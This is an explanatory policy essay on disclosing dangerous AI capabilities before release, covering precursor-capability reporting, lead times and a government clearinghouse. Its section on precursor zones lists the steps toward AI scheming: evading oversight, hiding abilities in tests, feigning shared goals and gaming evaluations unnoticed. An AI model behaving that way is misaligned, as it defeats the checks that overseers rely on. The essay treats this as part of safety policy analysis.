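# Early awareness of dangerous AI capabilities and the case for disclosure before release

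## What early awareness of AI capabilities means and what it is for

In AI policy, early awareness means that people outside a company learn what its new model can do before that model is in general use. The term concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The most important abilities to learn about are high-impact capabilities, which could cause severe harm at scale, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The developer normally finds out first because it runs the first capability evaluations, which test what a model can do rather than what it usually does. A cybersecurity agency, a hospital or another developer about to train a similar model can prepare only after learning what the developer found.

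*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) argues that early awareness has three benefits. Early awareness improves regulatory visibility, meaning a government's ability to see what AI systems can do and how companies are developing them. It gives researchers time to study a risk and build safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring, restricted access and protection against theft. It also helps outsiders verify whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or government has promised in advance to apply stronger safeguards. When the paper was written, information about a model's risks could arrive well after its release. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish the system card, its account of the model's tests and risks, until August. The paper covers the benefits in only a few sentences, however, and leaves out most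 of the steps by which a test result would make the world safer.

### Origins of the idea

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes evaluation as a source of early warning. Under its procedure, the developer first tests weaker models, either from earlier training runs or from small experiments leading up to the new model, and forecasts what the planned model will be able to do. During training, the developer repeats the tests at regular intervals. If a result is worrying, it can look for the cause, change the training methods, settle for a smaller model, or pause. So the developer is the first to use the warning. Outsiders learn about the risks through incident reports to regulators and other developers, risk assessments open to comment before release, scientific papers, and demonstrations for policymakers.

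The same paper makes a serious argument for holding results back. A company that shares results early may tip off its competitors, who then rush their own models out and spend less time on safety. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggested that developers might tell one another only that a model had passed some high threshold, and keep the details private until release. Pistillo and Stix reply that a government institute competes with nobody, so a company can tell it more, sooner, in confidence. This deals with rivalry fairly well, but it depends heavily on the institute's own security.

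Two months after the evaluation paper, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the case for early awareness from the regulator's side in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and they can spread fast once a model leaks or someone reproduces it. A regulator who knows little about what companies are building will pick the wrong targets or write rules that backfire. To give regulators better visibility, the paper proposed voluntary disclosure, mandatory reporting, audits, and protection for whistleblowers. It treated penalties and licences separately.

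*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out what information each recipient should get. Commercially sensitive material, such as a model's architecture or plans for coming training runs, would go to government alone. Test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. The government recipient would need the security to protect the information, the technical competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. The paper leaves open whether a report should be due a set number of days before release or when a model crosses a threshold. Pistillo and Stix proposed an earlier trigger, the first sign of a precursor capability, which is a simpler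 ability that a model must have before it can have a given high-impact one.

### What each use requires

Every use of early awareness depends on someone detecting the capability and telling a recipient who understands the report and can act in time. What counts as acting varies a good deal, as does the time available.

Suppose a developer's tests show that its unreleased model can find unknown flaws in common software and write working attacks on them. Regulatory visibility requires the developer to tell an agency, the agency's specialists to judge whether the finding is new, and the agency to respond, for example by asking for more tests, warning power grid operators or starting to draft a rule. Without the report, officials regulate based on the capabilities they already know about. Kolt and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, whose early drafts failed to address foundation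 models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that people disagree about whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe, and that disclosure could give policymakers evidence for deciding whether to regulate further.

A report produces these benefits only if someone can understand it and act on it. An agency without specialists cannot tell an alarming result from a routine one, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that industry can more easily capture an ignorant regulator. Even an agency that understands the result may lack the legal power to respond. Kolt and colleagues count legal authority among the things a recipient needs, while Pistillo and Stix see an advantage in recipients that are not regulators, since a company speaks more freely to a body that cannot punish it.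 If both are right, the office that hears first will often have to pass the news to another office that can act, which takes time. A few weeks' delay probably matters little for writing rules but could matter a lot for an urgent warning.

Building safeguards is the most time-sensitive use of early awareness. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why there is time to build them. Better chips and algorithms keep cutting the cost of reaching any given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements let the biggest spenders reach levels that nobody has reached before. Large developers therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first, and smaller ones reach it later for much less money. The paper concludes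 that how well society can protect itself depends on the time in between.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher, calls that interval an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she suggests that defenders could use it, for example, to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build new security tools with the best available models, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. She adds that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and means these as a sketch. None of this can begin until someone knows what to prepare for, and even knowing may not be enough. Toner grants that the buffer may prove too short, or the repairs too hard, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Pilz and colleagues note that in biology, attack may have such an advantage over defence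 that even a superior model is of limited help to the defender.

To build a safeguard, researchers usually need access to the model, or at least a description of how the testers got the dangerous behaviour out of it. That description is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, because it would also help an attacker with a similar model. Even the news that a capability exists can be hazardous. Shevlane and colleagues recall the saying that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.

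Checking a company's claim about a threshold requires detail more than speed. When a company announces that its model falls short of a threshold, outsiders can check this only if the company discloses the definition of the threshold, the test method and the results. The disclosure has to come beforehand if the check is to affect the decision to release. Anthropic admitted in *The case for targeted regulation* (2024) that the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify" whether any company kept to its own safety policy, or how its tests had come out.

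Disclosed test results can mislead. A low score may reflect weak elicitation, meaning that testers did too little to bring out the model's full ability with prompts, tools and further training. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason in steps greatly improved its performance. A model that can recognise a test might also behave well only during the test. Companies' incentives can distort disclosure too. Kolt and colleagues list deliberate misreporting among the obstacles, and warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing thoroughly. This last problem is the most troubling, because weaker tests would produce less of the information that disclosure is meant to provide. A duty to disclose would therefore have to come with a duty to test to some minimum standard.

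Even accurate capability checks are less decisive than their early advocates hoped. Anthropic had expected thresholds set in advance to give the whole industry clear points at which to act together. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review* reports that by 2026 the company acknowledged this had not fully worked and spoke of a "zone of ambiguity".

### Notice, publication, testing and approval

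People debating disclosure often conflate four arrangements: telling a government, telling the public, letting a government test the model, and needing the government's approval to release it. These differ in who learns what, who can stop a release, and when they happen in a model's life.

A model's life has roughly three stages. During training, the developer builds the model and can test unfinished versions of it. During internal use, the developer's own staff use the model, sometimes without the company ever releasing it. Release makes the model available to the public or to selected customers. The boundaries between these stages are not sharp. Anderljung and colleagues observed in 2023 that companies use models internally and try them out on a small scale before wide release, and that thieves can also steal a model before then. A rule that applies only from release would not cover internal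 use, these early trials or theft before release.

A disclosure duty, meaning a legal obligation to tell a government or the public about a model, does not by itself give anyone the power to stop the model. A developer can tell a government about a model at any stage. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, an example cited by Pistillo and Stix, requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the Act's test for high-impact capabilities, or after the provider learns that it will, which can happen during training.

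Developers usually tell the public about dangerous capabilities at release. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes a draft US federal law that would require developers to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as they deploy a new frontier model. A developer could comply by publishing on release day, which would give defenders no head start. Anyone can check a public report, which is an advantage over a confidential notice. But attackers can also read it, so it will tend to leave out the most sensitive findings.

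A government that tests a model itself does not have to rely on the developer's account. Testing before release requires the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can download and run the model, so a government can test it without asking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still well behind the best closed American models. Such testing informs the government but does not change who decides whether to release a model.

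Prior approval means that a developer may not release a model until an authority consents. Anderljung and colleagues compared it to licensing medicines, and thought it warranted only for the highest-risk activities and only where other approaches looked inadequate. They also discussed licences for developing models, similar to the special certificates that experimental aircraft need in the United States.

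In practice the categories overlap. A rule requires approval, whatever the law calls it, if the developer must wait for the authority's response before release, and only notice if the release can go ahead without one. It can be hard to establish which of these a rule requires, as in China. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* compares two scholars' readings of the same Chinese registration system. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many companies now merely register their security assessments instead of obtaining a licence. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld their acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety, which made registration work much like a licence.

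A bill in the US Senate, whose text Congress.wiki reproduces, falls in between. It would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system without complying with a federal evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill does not formally require the government's consent, but an official who decides what counts as compliance has something close to a veto. Voluntary arrangements can also drift towards government approval. In 2026, OpenAI showed its GPT-5.6 models to the US government, limited the launch at the government's request, and released them broadly after what Axios called a "green light". The Center for American Progress reads this sequence as formalising government approval.

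Delay and the burden on small companies are real objections to licensing, but they are much weaker objections to a short confidential notice.

### How much notice is enough

Lead time is the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when people who would misuse it can get it. Notice comes early enough if the lead time is at least as long as defenders need to check the finding and prepare. In a hypothetical case, a developer discovers on day 0 that its model has a dangerous cyber capability and releases the model with safeguards on day 90. On day 240, a rival model that anyone can download matches the capability. Defenders need 30 days to check the finding and another 150 to prepare, or 180 days in all.

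| Defenders learn on | Defences ready on | Lead time before release (day 90) | Lead time before the rival (day 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Day 180 | 90 days: too short | 240 days: enough |
| Day 60 | Day 240 | 30 days: too short | 180 days: just enough |
| Day 90 | Day 270 | None | 150 days: too short |

With notice on the day of discovery, the defences are ready 60 days before the rival arrives but 90 days after the release. Notice on release day is too late for both. Day 60 is the last day on which notice would still allow the defences to be ready when the rival arrives.

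In this example, even the strictest duty to report a discovery cannot protect against the release itself, because defenders would have had to start work 90 days before the developer found anything. The remaining options are to forecast capabilities from weaker models, postpone the release to day 180, or give defenders access to the model before everyone else. The day 90 deadline is less dangerous than the one for a downloadable model, because after day 90 the developer can still monitor users, ban them and improve its safeguards. Users can strip the safeguards out of a downloadable model, and nobody can recall the copies.

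The 150-day gap between release and rival is plausible, though most measured gaps are longer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, compared open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. For most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, as of October 2026.

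With the example's figures, notice on release day is enough only if the rival takes at least 180 days, or about six months, to catch up. The gaps in 2025 were at least that long, but a gap of four or five months is too short, so the case for notice before release has grown stronger as the gap has narrowed. The true gap may be a little smaller than estimated, because UK AISI did not make a special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. Its results also cover only cyber capabilities.

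The 150 days of preparation are a guess, and the figure does not reflect that defenders who repair a flaw in public software also reveal where it was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Preparation is therefore complete only when users have installed the repair, which may be well after programmers finish it.

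The date when a rival gets the capability can also change. Toner names two ways to lengthen the buffer: see the capability coming sooner, or delay its spread. Z.ai did something like the second in August 2026, when it gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

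## The 2024 proposal to report precursor capabilities before release

In the example with a release on day 90, defenders had to start work 90 days before the developer found the dangerous capability. Pistillo and Stix propose to gain that time by having developers report precursor capabilities, the simpler abilities that a dangerous one requires. Both work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They wrote in late 2024, when companies had promised to disclose a good deal about their models, but very little of it before release.

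### Reporting in 2024

Pistillo and Stix surveyed laws, voluntary codes and company policies and found that they were vague about what to report and when, and that they called for reports too late to be of much use. In 2023 leading companies had promised the White House that they would report "dangerous capabilities", but nobody had listed which capabilities counted. Signatories of Canada's voluntary code promised "sufficient information", which was also undefined. The G7 countries' code of conduct left open whether developers should report a capability when they discovered it or when they released the model. Anthropic said it would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than the company's second safety level, but gave no deadline. OpenAI's policy contained no promise to notify a government.

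The two authors also object to the two weeks that the EU's AI Act gives a company to report a high-impact capability. This is their weakest complaint, because a two-week delay is short compared with the months that defenders may need. It is a bigger problem if a company does not know what it must report, since it may then never report it.

The proposal built on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and did not request a new law. Sixteen companies made these voluntary promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). AGORA, a library of AI policy documents, has the full text under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and to monitor how close its models came to them. It also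 promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

Commitment VII requires companies to tell the public how they are keeping their promises, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. What they cannot publish, they should still share in more detail with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it is headquartered, so Anthropic would tell the US government, and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name Zhipu, would tell the Chinese government. The commitment has no deadline, and "as appropriate" leaves most of the decision to the company.

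Pistillo and Stix would read "more detailed information" to include precursor capabilities. This reading is generous, but it has some support elsewhere in the text. A company that monitors how close a model is to a threshold must already have some idea of what lies below it.

### Precursors, zones and red lines

The 2024 proposal describes precursors as "but for" skills, meaning strictly necessary ones. For example, a thief who wants to empty a vault must first be able to see or feel the vault and hold tools, then needs good coordination and a knowledge of locks, and eventually needs a locksmith's skill. Skills further along are closer to the burglary and also more specific to it, since coordination is useful for thousands of innocent activities and locksmithing for only a few.

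If a dangerous capability requires a precursor skill, a model that lacks the skill also lacks the capability. Having the skill is much weaker evidence that a model has the capability, just as being able to hold a screwdriver is weak evidence that someone can open a vault.

Pistillo and Stix took the idea from event-tree analysis, a method in nuclear safety. An engineer starts with a mishap, such as a burst cooling pipe, and asks whether each safety system in turn works. Each answer opens a branch, and each path ends in safety or damage. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and the containment then fails one time in 10. Multiplying these gives a release of radiation once in a million years. The borrowing is fairly loose, because precursors come without probabilities. An official who hears that a model has gained one more precursor can't calculate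 how much the danger has grown, as an engineer can when the emergency cooling breaks down.

Pistillo and Stix arrange precursors in zones along a gradient that ends at a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Some companies already had partial lists. Anthropic, for example, named self-replication, gathering resources and exploiting software flaws among the simpler steps towards a model that could survive on its own. Pistillo and Stix want every company to use the same complete list for each dangerous capability, including the causal links between its items.

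The proposal's example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The lightest zone contains abilities such as reasoning about itself and about other people's ability to affect it. The second zone includes achieving goals, reasoning that its goals differ from other people's, and reasoning about pursuing them covertly. In the third, a model can work out that discovery would make success less likely and that it would need to evade or weaken oversight. In the fourth, it can act covertly, hide its abilities in tests and pretend to share its developers' goals. In the fifth, it can do much of this under strong oversight, and at the red line it can game its evaluations without anyone noticing.

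Some of these links are convincing. A model could hardly reason about undermining human oversight if it could not reason that humans can affect it. The authors offer the list only as an illustration and say a full version would be a network of arrows between particular abilities rather than a single line.

The example also raises a difficulty that the proposal does not discuss. From the fourth zone on, the model can hide its capabilities, so it may look in tests like a model from an earlier zone. Test results are most trustworthy while the model is still too weak to falsify them. For scheming, this is a better argument for early reporting than the extra time it provides.

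### A cyberattack example, and whether abilities arrive in order

Pistillo and Stix name cyberattack as a high-impact capability but do not divide it into zones. In one possible division, the red line is a model that can carry out a whole attack on a well-defended network without an expert's help.

| Zone | What the model can do | What a report could prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write code and operate a computer through typed commands | Nothing |
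| 2 | Recognise common kinds of flaw in a program | More frequent tests by the developer |
| 3 | Turn a published flaw into a working attack | Faster installation of repairs |
| 4 | Find unknown flaws in widely used software and write attacks on them | Early access to the model for software makers |
| 5 | Break into a test network and move from machine to machine | Emergency exercises at hospitals and power companies |
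| Red line | Carry out the whole attack unaided | Stronger safeguards before any release |

Zone 4 fails the "but for" test because a model could cross the red line without passing through it. An attacker with a stolen password does not need a software flaw, and an attacker whose victim is slow to install updates can use a published one. Epoch AI found, for example, that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published repairs into attacks. If a model took either route, an institute waiting for a report about unknown flaws would get no warning.

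There are two ways to repair the scheme. One is to narrow the red line to attacks on networks with no known flaws and no stolen passwords, but this would leave out many of the attacks that hospitals suffer. The other is to draw several routes to the same red line, which is more accurate. The absence of one skill would then rule out only one route, so the scheme would lose much of the certainty that made necessary skills attractive.

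A criminal who knows how to break into networks but cannot write code needs only the code from a model. The necessary skills can be divided among the criminal, the model and software tools, so a test of the model alone can miss what they can do together. The vault comparison also relies on the order in which people learn skills, which a language model may not follow. It may write a good attack program while failing at tasks that any human attacker would find easy.

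Even if every step toward a dangerous capability is necessary, a model may take several at once. The precursor and the dangerous capability then appear together, so reporting the precursor gives no early warning. Better elicitation can cause such a jump without any new training, as it did for GPT-3. A large training run can also take a model through two or three steps between tests.

Some evidence favours a gradual climb. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* describes the UK AI Security Institute's simplified tests of skills that self-replication would need, such as obtaining computing resources and passing identity checks. Models succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time in 2023 and more than 60 per cent by mid-2025, though the institute still thought real-world replication unlikely. Anyone following those scores had about two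 years of warning. But a rising average on simplified tests does not show that the last steps will be equally slow, or that models acquire the skills in a fixed order. Zones probably give a rough measure of progress but predict the next step poorly.

### When to report, and how many false alarms

Under the proposal, a developer reports a precursor capability when its evaluations first identify it, before the model's release. Companies often use a new model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. The proposal could therefore give considerably earlier notice than reporting at release.

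Pistillo and Stix point out that other industries already report performance before selling a product. Applicants for a US nuclear licence state the plant's maximum power, and laser makers state the maximum radiant power. These comparisons are of limited help because power is a physical quantity with an agreed method of measurement, while a model's score depends on how hard the testers tried. The nuclear regulator also uses the figure to decide whether to grant a permit, whereas Pistillo and Stix do not propose requiring prior approval.

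Their rule would also produce a great many reports about models that are nowhere near a red line. Suppose 2 models in every 100 have a certain dangerous capability, and the capability requires a certain precursor. Every model with the capability then has the precursor too, so the chance that a model with the precursor is dangerous is

Pr(capability given precursor) = Pr(capability) ÷ Pr(precursor).

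If 95 models in 100 have the precursor, the chance is 2 in 95, or 2.1 per cent, and the institute learns almost nothing from the report. The chance rises to 20 per cent if only 10 models have the precursor, and to 50 per cent if only 4 do.

Most early precursors are now uninformative. Today's frontier models can reason about themselves, pursue goals over many steps and discuss the oversight they are under, which covers most of the first two zones for scheming. The proposal's figure lists sixteen abilities before the red line. If each of the twenty signatories reported all sixteen for one new model, the institutes would receive 320 reports about scheming alone, and most would contain nothing new.

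The obvious remedy is to require a report only when a precursor is new to the whole industry or still rare. But a company does not know what its rivals have reported in confidence, so an institute would have to publish a list of precursors that no longer need reporting. The list would reveal a little about how far the best models had come, but this seems acceptable. It would also need frequent revision, because a rare precursor may become universal within a year.

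A false alarm does little harm if a specialist reads the report and files it, but it is disruptive if the report automatically triggers a public warning or a delay. Early zones should therefore trigger only extra tests, with more disruptive responses reserved for precursors that few models have.

### Who should receive reports, and how securely

Pistillo and Stix would send the reports to national AI safety institutes, such as UK AISI and its American counterpart, and have the institutes coordinate the next steps. O'Brien and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar role, which they called an "information clearinghouse". Most of the institutes are not regulators, and they employ people who can understand the results.

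The EU's AI Office is an exception, since it can investigate companies and order them to correct violations. The proposal includes a firewall between the unit that receives reports and the units that enforce the law. A comparable rule lets staff at European financial regulators pass on confidential information only in a form that doesn't identify individual firms. Another suggestion is leniency of the kind found in European cartel law, where the first company to bring sufficient evidence pays no fine. Leniency fits this case badly, because a company that discovers a precursor has done nothing wrong. A legal safe harbour, a promise not to use the report against the company, would fit better.

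Reporting in confidence to an institute addresses Shevlane and colleagues' worry about a race between companies, but only if the reports do not leak to competitors or attackers. Pistillo and Stix therefore want the institute to tighten its security as a precursor gets closer to the red line. Reports on early precursors would need only ordinary confidentiality. Reports on later ones might be classified as secret or top secret, open only to officials and company employees with security clearance. Classification would also exempt the reports from freedom of information requests. Pistillo and Stix believed that UK AISI was then handling company information at "official", the lowest British classification level, with extra markings for sensitive and commercial material.

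Rivalry between states is harder to deal with. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists national security partners among those UK AISI discusses its findings with. These partners need the findings for defence, but an intelligence service may also have its own use for an unknown software flaw. A foreign government or company may not see a recipient with such partners as neutral.

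Secrecy also works against the purpose of the warning. As a model approaches the red line, more hospitals, software makers and network operators need to know, but under this scheme fewer people are allowed to read the report. The 2024 proposal mentions a partial solution from intelligence work called the tearline, a version of a secret report that leaves out its sources and methods. A hospital could be told to install a certain update by Friday without learning which model had found the flaw. The instruction would still hint at where the flaw is, so it has to wait until the repair is ready.

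Finally, institutes in different countries would alert one another when a model reached a precursor, provided the recipient could protect the information. Pistillo and Stix think this is feasible because governments exchange secrets every day. The EU has agreements on classified information with both Britain and the United States, and American agencies already mark documents with the countries that may see them. UK AISI had also given its US counterpart its test results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

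Exchanging results is much easier between two institutes than among ten. If each of ten recipients had an independent 2 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that because Britain and the United States are home to frontier companies, their institutes should share some kinds of information with the wider group, withhold others, and judge the rest case by case.

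### Industry's answer for biology

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out its view of what to share from tests of biological capabilities. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides the information from such tests into three tiers.

| Tier | Who may see it | Main contents |
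|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, general methods, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and some suppliers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, outline of how testers strengthened the model |
| Private | Those responsible for protecting against the risk, including government agencies when appropriate | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test sets |

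The Forum is concerned about both information hazards and what it calls attention hazards, in which a report makes people aware of a misuse they had not considered. The results can therefore change the tier. For example, a report would normally name the model, but not if the model has an unrepaired weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Details of a weakness could go to a wider group after the repair, or after a fixed period such as twelve months.

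Some experts the Forum consulted wanted companies to be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need the evidence to check such a claim, and if the claim is true, the evidence contains little that could help an attacker. Once a model has crossed a threshold, researchers might publish only the general level of risk. This approach suits precursor capabilities because the absence of a necessary skill is both the most conclusive finding and the safest to publish.

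The tiers are more practical than the zones in one respect, because a company can sort a report by its contents today without waiting for the industry to agree on how dangerous abilities develop. They also permit competitors to share some detailed methods, so the member companies evidently did not think every exchange with a rival would encourage racing. But the tiers set no deadline for reporting to governments, and the experts could not agree on whether to publish elicitation methods, which outsiders need to interpret a low score.

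### What became of the proposal by late 2026

Pistillo and Stix wanted a reporting system in place before the Paris summit of February 2025. That month, Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) added a second use for the zones, as tripwires in companies' own safety policies, and suggested that the Frontier Model Forum lead developers towards a preliminary consensus. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025, and describes capability thresholds as a common feature of the policies in its original 2024 study. A shared list of precursors could still come from industry, in which case companies would write the definitions that determine what they report. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch their own standards body by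 early 2027, without government oversight.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published in November, is the closest that governments have come to the proposal on timing. Nine governments signed it, including those of Britain, France, Canada and Japan, as did nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, China and Google did not. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". They do not define a precursor signal, which could be a near miss as easily as a new ability, and they set no deadline. Pistillo and Stix's complaint about vague terms and missing dates, made two years earlier, therefore still applies.

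The proposal's choice of recipient has fared better. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* recounts that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described voluntary work with UK AISI and CAISI to test and strengthen the companies' safeguards. The companies gave the institutes access to their systems, which can reveal more than a written report but covers only what a company chooses to make available. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models, but says the institute does not seek to impose requirements on them.

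Security practice has moved towards sorting information by hazard, as the Forum does, rather than by zone. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute advises evaluators to publish their methods, uncertainties and limitations, and to withhold details that could enable misuse.

The international alert system has made the least progress. The institutes of nine countries and the European Commission launched a network in San Francisco in November 2024, with a *Mission statement* (2024) about cooperation on safety. Pistillo and Stix had hoped work on an early-warning pipeline would begin there. In December 2025 the members dropped "Safety" from the network's name and refocused it on measurement, with Britain as coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains. Their main product since then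 is a guide to choosing tests, eliciting abilities and making results comparable, presented in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide is useful groundwork, because an alert from one institute is hard for another to interpret if the two measure abilities differently, but it does not oblige anyone to send an alert.

On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Under the plan, humans would stay in control of AI, developers would be open about what they know and quick to report incidents, independent experts would check how developers manage risks, and AI would be kept from bad actors. Burnham also offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries. The G20 includes the United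 States and China, so a G20 agreement would cover the two largest AI powers, which the Paris Declaration does not. The call for openness about what developers know could cover precursor capabilities, but the announcement does not mention them, and a duty to report only incidents would begin after something had gone wrong. UK AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

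## The proposal for a government clearinghouse for capability reports

Pistillo and Stix focused mainly on what companies should report and when. A few months earlier, in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) had worked out what should happen after a report arrives. They interviewed 66 experts and proposed a US government office that would collect reports of high-impact capabilities and pass them to people who could act on them. They call these capabilities "dual-use" and point out that some can also help defenders. For example, a software maker could look for unknown flaws in its product with the same model an attacker would use.

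The proposal copies a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, the maker writes a fix, and the flaw becomes public once users can install it. Publishing sooner would help attackers, and never publishing would leave users unaware that they need to update. When the finder doesn't know whom to tell, or the flaw affects many companies' products, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can notify everyone concerned.

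### From finder to defender

In the proposed scheme, a finder is anyone who discovers that a model has a dangerous capability. This would usually be the developer, but it could also be a testing organisation under contract, a government tester or an independent researcher. The finder reports to the coordinator, which judges how serious the finding is and sends it to defenders. Defenders include government agencies, other AI companies, and businesses such as DNA suppliers and the owners of large computing centres.

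A report would identify the model, its developer and how sensitive the information is. It would list all the dangerous-capability tests that the developer ran during training and before release, with their results. It would also describe the safeguards, the plans for responding to an incident, and the computing power used for training. O'Brien and colleagues would leave out the model's architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning techniques, because thieves could use these to build a competing system. But Kolt and colleagues would have developers give the architecture to government in confidence.

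If reports leave out fine-tuning techniques, a government laboratory may fail to reproduce a capability that testers brought out by fine-tuning, and dismiss a correct warning. The coordinator would need some way to ask for the method when a finding depends on it.

The coordinator would rank reports using a system like the one the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses for software flaws. CISA assesses factors such as how easily an attacker could automate an attack and how much the public would suffer, then assigns each flaw an instruction such as "track", "attend" or "act". An instruction is more useful to a busy official than a score out of ten, but the people who apply the system must agree on what its categories mean. O'Brien and colleagues warn that one person may take a "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

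Each serious report would go to a standing working group for its field. The tentative leads are the health department for biological weapons, CISA for cyberattacks and the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear weapons. The coordinator would handle models that act autonomously in dangerous ways, since no existing agency clearly has that job. Reports of threats that could kill hundreds of people or more would go to the president and the National Security Council.

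O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to process between 100 and 1,000 reports. The estimate is plausible for the companies they had in mind. If ten developers each tested their models four times a year in six fields and reported every result, the office would receive 240 reports a year. At 1,000 reports, each employee would handle just over one a week, which is manageable for routine results but too fast for findings that need a laboratory experiment.

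### Four gaps

The scheme responds to four gaps that the researchers found in American arrangements in 2024, in evaluation, reporting, coordination and defence. In evaluation, tests were unreliable, a test built for one company's model might not work on another's, and nobody had agreed which results were alarming. In reporting, companies and researchers had good reasons to keep quiet. In coordination, no office was responsible for distributing what the government learned. A Commerce Department bureau was collecting some test results under a 2023 executive order, but it was poorly placed to share them widely and its legal authority was open to challenge. In defence, nobody was clearly responsible for handling some of the risks, such as deception by a model.

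The proposal addresses the last three gaps much better than the first. It recommends money for government testing, but otherwise assumes that good tests exist and will improve. If testers miss a capability, the clearinghouse will have no report of it to share.

The coordination gap has since grown. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), ending its reporting requirement. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee had anticipated that a new administration might rescind the order in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (2024), a shorter version of the proposal. They wanted Congress to write the reporting requirement into law and make the same Commerce Department bureau the coordinator.

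### What defenders do with the extra time

O'Brien and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases. In one, a company discovers partway through a training run that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security to prevent theft of the model. Over the following months, agencies and the company use the model to search several infrastructure sectors for flaws so they can be repaired. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, but the attack has minimal effect.

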